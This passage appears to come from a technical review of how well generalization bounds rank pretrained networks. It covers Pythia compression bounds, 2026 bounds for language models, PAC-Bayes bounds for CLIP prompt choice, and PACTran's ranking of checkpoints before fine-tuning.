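They also report correlations of 97.9% and 99.1% with GPT-2's accuracy and perplexity on other tasks, and describe the bounds as predictive of performance there. But these correlations are for an estimate of the quantity on the left of the inequality, not for the bounds, which follow the opposite trend. They estimated that quantity by letting LLaMA 2 draw new next tokens and measuring the GPT-2 models' loss on them. One would expect a language model's loss on one set of text to track its loss on others, and perplexity is a transformed loss.

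### When the data grows with the model

In practice, developers with more computing power usually enlarge the model and the dataset together. Finzi and colleagues study the case where this is done in the most efficient proportion, which is about 20 training tokens per weight. For a model with N weights, trained on D tokens and quantised to b bits per weight, their bound is

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap, with C ≈ b · ln 2 · N/D.

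The bound applies to a smoothed, quantised copy of the model and has the same restriction to training contexts. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and the quantisation gap is the loss added by rounding the weights. The main improvement over the earlier token-level bound is that the largest term grows with C instead of √C, which makes that term smaller because C is well below 1.

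Finzi and colleagues computed the bound for Pythia, a family of open models from 70 million to 12 billion weights whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They chose versions that had seen about 20 tokens per weight, and left out the 12-billion model because it didn't quantise properly. With 4 bits per weight, C is about 0.14, which gives these approximate values in nats:

| Term | 70 million weights | 7 billion weights |
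|---|---|---|
| C ln V (cost of describing the model) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| √(2C) (cost of smoothing) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Σ√C (variation in the loss) | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The last row uses their fitted curve, Σ = 0.27 + 8,337 · N^(−0.54). The quantisation gap also falls with model size and is a fraction of a nat. The predicted gap therefore shrinks as the models grow, but the two largest terms stay constant and total about 2 nats, which is about as large as the training loss.

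This is consistent with the rising bounds for GPT-2 and LLaMA. Those comparisons divide every model's size by the same number of tokens, so C grows with the model. For Pythia, Finzi and colleagues increase the data in proportion to model size, which keeps C fixed. Whether the bound ranks a larger model first or last depends mainly on whether the data grows with the model.

They also try to show that C should fall. A model can't contain more information than training put into it, and an upper limit on that amount is the sum, over all training tokens, of how much higher the loss was at the time than at the end. If the loss averages 3.0 nats during training and finishes at 2.5, the model contains at most about 0.5 nats per training token. For Pythia, this total grows roughly with the square root of N, more slowly than the number of tokens. At the sizes tested, this method gives worse bounds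 than counting bits, and the fitted curves cross only at 20 to 30 billion weights.

Finzi and colleagues compare their bound with the training loss, which also falls with model size, rather than with gaps measured on held-out text. They argue indirectly that the gap must shrink, because if it didn't fall at least as fast as the avoidable part of the training loss, it would eventually dominate the test loss, which nobody has observed. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns a broad trend across sizes and provides no rank correlation. A gap near zero is also far below a prediction of 2 nats.

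### Bounds from 2026

More recent bounds for released language models mostly use new data or address a later stage of training. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, leave GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B unchanged and analyse their internal activations. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If a dataset uses P of the dictionary's m features, their complexity measure is

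P · ln(e·m/P).

With around 50,000 sequences, the bound becomes nonvacuous. The sequences are held out, and both the model and the autoencoder are fixed before anyone looks at them, so an ordinary average with an allowance for sampling error would also give a valid bound. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that it would be tighter. For a loss with a range of 19 bits, that allowance is about 0.1 bits at 95% confidence, whereas their measure would add about 8 bits if P were 10,000 and m 25,000. They defend their measure as a link between generalisation and the model's internal structure, but the bound doesn't measure how much the model overfitted its pretraining data.

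*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) comes closer to comparing bounds with real gaps. It plots bounds beside the true gap in loss for different training lengths and dataset sizes on half-moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The new bounds are consistently tighter than earlier bounds with sound proofs. The experiments also cover classifiers for hateful tweets, made by training only a final layer on top of Gemma-4-E2B and other language models. These results show how tight the bounds are, not how well they rank networks. Another 2026 paper, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, covers training in which a program can check the model's answers.

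Bazinet and colleagues also apply their surrogate-based bounds to two language models, versions of DistilBERT and GPT-2 that classify Amazon reviews.

### Choosing prompts for CLIP

Bounds become much tighter when the pretrained network stays fixed and people choose only a small addition to it. For example, CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, can classify images without further training. The user writes a short text, called a prompt, for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose prompt fits the image best. Only the choice of prompts can overfit the labelled images.

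Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, apply a PAC-Bayes bound to the choice of prompts. Their prior is a language model, LLaMA-7B, which assigns a probability to every possible prompt. As in a compression bound, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the chosen prompts' probability under the prior.

On ImageNet, a uniform prior over CLIP's 49,408 tokens requires 10.8 nats per token. Ten tokens for each of 1,000 classes therefore require 108,000 nats, which adds 20.5 percentage points to the training error in the bound. Using the language model as the prior reduces this addition to 7.6 points, which corresponds to roughly 15,000 nats. The resulting bound is 31.9%, and the test error is 25.6%.

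The table covers prompts that people wrote and prompts found by a greedy search, which adds one token at a time to lower the training error. B-16 and L-14 are CLIP models, and L-14 is the larger.

| Dataset | Classifier | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | B-16, search | 5.0% | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-14, search | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-14, handwritten | 4.0% | 4.0% | 7.8% |
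| CIFAR-100 | B-16, search | 20.8% | 25.5% | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-14, search | 14.2% | 18.0% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-14, handwritten | 22.1% | 22.1% | 33.9% |

These bounds are very tight for a method that holds back no labelled data. However, they assume that CLIP never saw the training images, which nobody can check because CLIP's training data isn't public. They also take the quality of CLIP's features as given and limit only how much the choice of prompts can add to the error.

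Akinwande and colleagues recommend the bound for choosing between classifiers. They support this with scatter plots of bound against test error, from searches with different prompt lengths and amounts of data, and report no rank correlation. Their published figures allow a small count. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the satellite images of fMoW and the household objects of OfficeHome, there are ten pairs of classifiers for the same dataset. (This leaves out one fMoW row that gives a training error of 72.5% and a test error of 40.2%, probably a mistake.)

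| Quantity | In line with test error | In line with gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full bound | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Training error alone | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Complexity term alone | not counted | 3 of 10 |

The bound and the training error put the classifiers in the same order, as they did for the 30 ImageNet networks. Most of the pairs that the bound and the gap put in opposite orders involve handwritten prompts. These fit the training images less closely than prompts found by search, so their errors are higher but their gaps are close to zero. Ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they provide no evidence that the bound ranks these classifiers by gap.

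The bound does rise with the gap as prompts get longer, because the language model tends to assign longer prompts lower probability. The gap stays small even for the longest prompts, and the greedy search can't fit random labels, unlike ordinary training of a whole network.

A comparison with another way of adapting CLIP goes badly for the bounds. With 20 labelled images per class, Akinwande and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features:

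| Dataset | Method | Test error | Gap (points) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Prompt search | 13.8% | 11.8 | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear classifier | 3.8% | 3.8 | 259.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Prompt search | 36.7% | 21.1 | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear classifier | 19.8% | 19.8 | 371.5% |

The linear classifier has the lower test error and the smaller gap on both datasets, but its bound is far higher. Prompts have short descriptions under a language model, while the bound for the linear classifier uses a generic Gaussian prior over thousands of weights. The order of the bounds here depends on how good a prior the researchers had for each method.

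### Ranking checkpoints before fine-tuning

Someone with a new classification task may have dozens of pretrained networks to start from and too little time to fine-tune them all. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *PACTran*, use a PAC-Bayes score to predict which will do best. For each network, or checkpoint, they freeze everything except the final layer and find the distribution Q over that layer's weights that minimises

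average training loss under Q + KL(Q‖P)/λ,

where λ is a constant that sets the weight of the divergence. The full bound has one more term, but it is the same for every checkpoint and so doesn't affect the order. With Gaussian distributions, the score becomes approximately

training loss + penalty on the squared weights + flatness term,

and the flatness term grows with the total curvature of the training loss. The score thus joins a norm to a kind of sharpness, much as the early PAC-Bayes measures did.

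The target is the test error after fine-tuning, not the gap. Ding and colleagues took 16 ResNet-50s that had learned from ImageNet in different ways and fine-tuned each on nine tasks. They computed the scores from only a few labelled images per class. The table gives Kendall's τ with the test error, averaged over tasks:

| Score | 2 images per class | 5 images per class | 10 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
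| PACTran, Gaussian, fixed constants | 0.654 | 0.673 | 0.641 |
| Training loss + weight penalty only | 0.139 | 0.153 | 0.174 |
| Validation error of a linear classifier | 0.374 | 0.420 | 0.480 |

With two images per class, PACTran ranks about 17% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 31% for the validation error and 43% for the score without the flatness term. This is some of the best evidence that a PAC-Bayes quantity can rank released networks by a useful property. The training loss alone can't explain the improvement from the flatness term.

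PACTran's advantage over the validation error depends on having little data. On tasks with at least 100 classes and ten images per class, the validation error reaches a τ of 0.835, compared with 0.778 for PACTran. PACTran's lead comes from tasks with fewer classes, where half of the sample is too small to be a good validation set.

PACTran's lead over the validation error is also smaller in a second experiment, with 108 networks that answer questions about pictures. With 200 examples, τ is 0.582 for PACTran and 0.528 for the validation error, which corresponds to 21% and 24% of pairs reversed. A grid search chose the two constants in PACTran's score by comparison with validation errors, and each was 100 times smaller than its fixed value in the first experiment, so it's unclear how well one fixed version of the score would do on a new kind of task.

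The theory doesn't fully cover this use either. The score describes a network with a frozen body and a new final layer, but the test errors come from networks that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned. They present the score's success on these networks as an empirical finding and don't report the networks' generalisation gaps. Correlating the flatness term alone with those gaps would test whether it predicts overfitting or mainly identifies checkpoints whose features suit the task.
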